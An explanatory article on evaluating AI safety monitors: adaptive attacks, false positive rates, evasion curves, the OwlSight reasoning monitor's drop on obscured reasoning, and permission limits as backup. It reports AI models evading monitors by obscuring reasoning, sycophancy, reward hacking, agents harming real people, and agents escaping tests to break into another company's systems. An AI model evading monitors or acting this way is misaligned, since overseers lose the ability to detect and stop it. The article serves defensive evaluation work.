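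Training against a monitor can still be worthwhile if it is hard to fool. In one of Wong and colleagues' tasks, a model could earn partial reward by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses about their illnesses. Penalties from a basic judge reduced this behavior somewhat. After the researchers used a stronger judge, made it flag more readily and added easier questions, the behavior fell to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, with no loss of performance. In a second task, writing biographies, the original judge hadn't reduced invented facts, but the same kinds of changes fully suppressed them.

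### How to test a monitor

A test has to measure the harm an attacker could do with the monitor in place. The tester first runs an attack that ignores the monitor, to measure the full payload effect. An adaptive attacker then optimizes against the monitor while the tester holds the false positive rate fixed. The tester measures the payload effect of the attacks that evade the monitor, then repeats the search at several limits on detection to trace the trade-off between evasion and payload effect. The table gives an invented example of what a tester would miss by leaving out each part.

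| Part left out | What the test would show | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with no monitor | The best attack does 20 units of harm when it passes | Whether the monitor reduced the harm from 100 units or the attack was always that weak |
| Adaptive attacker | The monitor catches 98% of attacks | It catches only 40% of attacks that target it |
| Payload effect | 60% of attacks pass | Those attacks keep only a fifth of their effect |
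| Fixed false positive rate | A new version catches 70% instead of 40% | It flags 10% of harmless cases instead of 1% |
| Whole curve | The most harmful attack does 12 units on average | How much harm a more cautious attacker could do |

For jailbreaks, a baseline without safeguards is hard to get because companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without that training, so that researchers can measure how much jailbreaks reduce performance on genuinely harmful tasks. A test also needs a baseline for harmless work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing a defended agent's usefulness with an undefended one's, and recording how much extra computing the defense uses and how often it requires a person's approval.

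The strength of the test attacks can greatly change a monitor's measured miss rate. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production on a fixed set of tasks, varying only how they produced the attacks. The monitor missed 0.5% to 20.8% of attacks from one method, depending on how far the researchers had optimized them. When they compared methods at their most effective, the miss rate ranged from 6.4% to 23.0%. They had optimized the attacks only against other monitors, so an attacker with access to this one might do better.

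More optimization doesn't solve every problem with test attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) explains that developers usually have to fabricate examples because no real ones exist before release. Griffin and colleagues found that fabricated examples can contain artifacts that affect the monitor's verdict, such as reasoning about a "side task" that doesn't appear in the instructions the monitor sees. Testers therefore have to argue that their examples resemble what a real model would do, which Griffin and colleagues consider an open problem. A monitor tested on real examples may still miss cases. AISI tested one on examples of cheating that people had found, then used it to count attempts to cheat in its own evaluations, and reported the counts as lower bounds for this reason.

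Testers should measure the payload effect only among attacks that pass the monitor, because the most harmful attacks may also be the easiest to catch. Suppose 100 attempts have an average effect of 50 units, but the 30 that pass average only 5. The average harm per attempt is then 1.5 units, whereas multiplying 50 by the 30% pass rate would give 15.

The right false positive rate depends on how many harmless cases there are. Suppose a company's monitor checks a million outputs a day, 100 of which are harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor that catches 90 of the harmful outputs also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A tester who compares monitors at a false positive rate too high to use in practice may choose the wrong one.

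Two curves can cross, as in this invented comparison. Each cell gives the greatest effect an attack can have when it passes the monitor, then the average harm after allowing for the attacks the monitor catches.

| Chance of detection the attacker accepts | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 (average 9.5) | 40 (average 38) |
| 20% | 50 (average 40) | 45 (average 36) |
| 50% | 90 (average 45) | 50 (average 25) |

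An attacker who only wants to do the most harm on average would do 45 units of harm against monitor A and 38 against monitor B, so B is better against that attacker. Against an attacker who will accept no more than a 5% chance of detection, A is much better. A spammer may resemble the first attacker, and a model that expects its developer to retrain it after one detection may resemble the second. A test at a single point would favor one monitor without showing that the choice depends on the attacker.

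### How OwlSight did on compressed and obscured reasoning

A monitor released in October 2026 shows how much these details affect how a robustness result should be read. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read another model's reasoning and look for whatever behavior a user describes. They tested it on nearly 16,000 pieces of reasoning in 11 categories, including deception, sabotage and leaks of private information. They scored it from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of target cases it flagged by the share of other cases it did not flag.

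The researchers then had another model write two new versions of the reasoning, one that was shorter and one that kept the meaning but removed explicit signs of the behavior. They tested both specific instructions to the monitor, such as "has this email password leaked?", and general ones, such as "has private information leaked?"

| Instructions | Original | Compressed | Obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
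| Specific | 69.6 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| General | 66.8 | 60.8 | 56.4 |

The average scores fell only moderately after the reasoning was obscured, especially with specific instructions. But the score on sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's opinion or to an authority, fell from 74.7 to 34.0 even with specific instructions. This category accounts for more than half of the fall in the average. Several others hardly changed or improved slightly. A stable score can also mean that the monitor was poor to begin with. On reward hacking, it scored 7.5 before the reasoning was obscured and 10.0 afterwards.

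Monitors with the same score can also have different false positive rates. A monitor that flags 70% of target cases and passes 95% of other cases gets 66.5, and so does one that flags 95% and passes 70%. The second raises six times as many false alarms. However, the researchers kept OwlSight's decision thresholds the same after the rewriting, which avoided giving it an unfair advantage.

Nobody optimized the rewritten reasoning against OwlSight, so an adaptive attacker could lower the scores further. The test also doesn't measure whether evasion weakens the harmful behavior, because the models had finished their tasks before their reasoning was rewritten. A model that had to reason in obscured language from the start might have done worse at the harmful behavior, or failed. The results therefore show how well OwlSight works on rewritten reasoning, but not how much harm a model could do while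 evading it. OwlSight's developers describe it as one part of an oversight system, not a safeguard on its own.

### When a monitor needs limits behind it

An attack that loses most of its effect by evading a monitor may still do enough harm to matter. If the attack steals 15 files instead of 100, the defender has succeeded, unless one of the 15 contains the key to everything else. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when arguing that the model is safe, unless they have measured the loss for the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

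The alternative is to limit what the system can do, for example by restricting its permissions, internet access or spending. Such limits reduce the harm from attacks that the monitor misses. They matter most when a single missed act could do intolerable, irreversible harm, or when the harm would be complete before anyone could respond to an alarm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm from an agent's mistakes or misconduct grows with its access and the stakes of its task.

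Limits can also make monitoring more effective. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills could send a thief $10 million in one payment, and the monitor misses 1% of such payments. The average loss per attempt is $100,000. If a person must approve any payment above $1,000, the thief needs many small payments, which may look so ordinary that the monitor misses 80% of them. But if misses are independent and the first detection stops the theft, an average of only four payments get through, for a loss of $4,000. The loss is 25 times smaller, even though the monitor misses a much larger share of payments, because the thief has to evade it repeatedly. The drawback is that someone has to approve every large legitimate payment.

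AISI combined both kinds of protection after its agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work, which included tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. A monitor that only reads records afterwards can't prevent the harm it finds, so the overt attack in the first example would do its full 100 units of harm under such a monitor.

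Limits on an agent's actions can also fail, and attackers can optimize against them as they do against monitors. The paper on out-of-band defenses, which enforce such limits from outside the model, proposes testing them against attackers who know the rules. It warns that without such tests, reported success rates may mislead, as they did for earlier defenses.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that companies tightened their restrictions after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. A company can't contain behavior it can't detect. In one of those incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the OwlSight paper, OpenAI later concluded that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted its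 security team more than a day before the breach.
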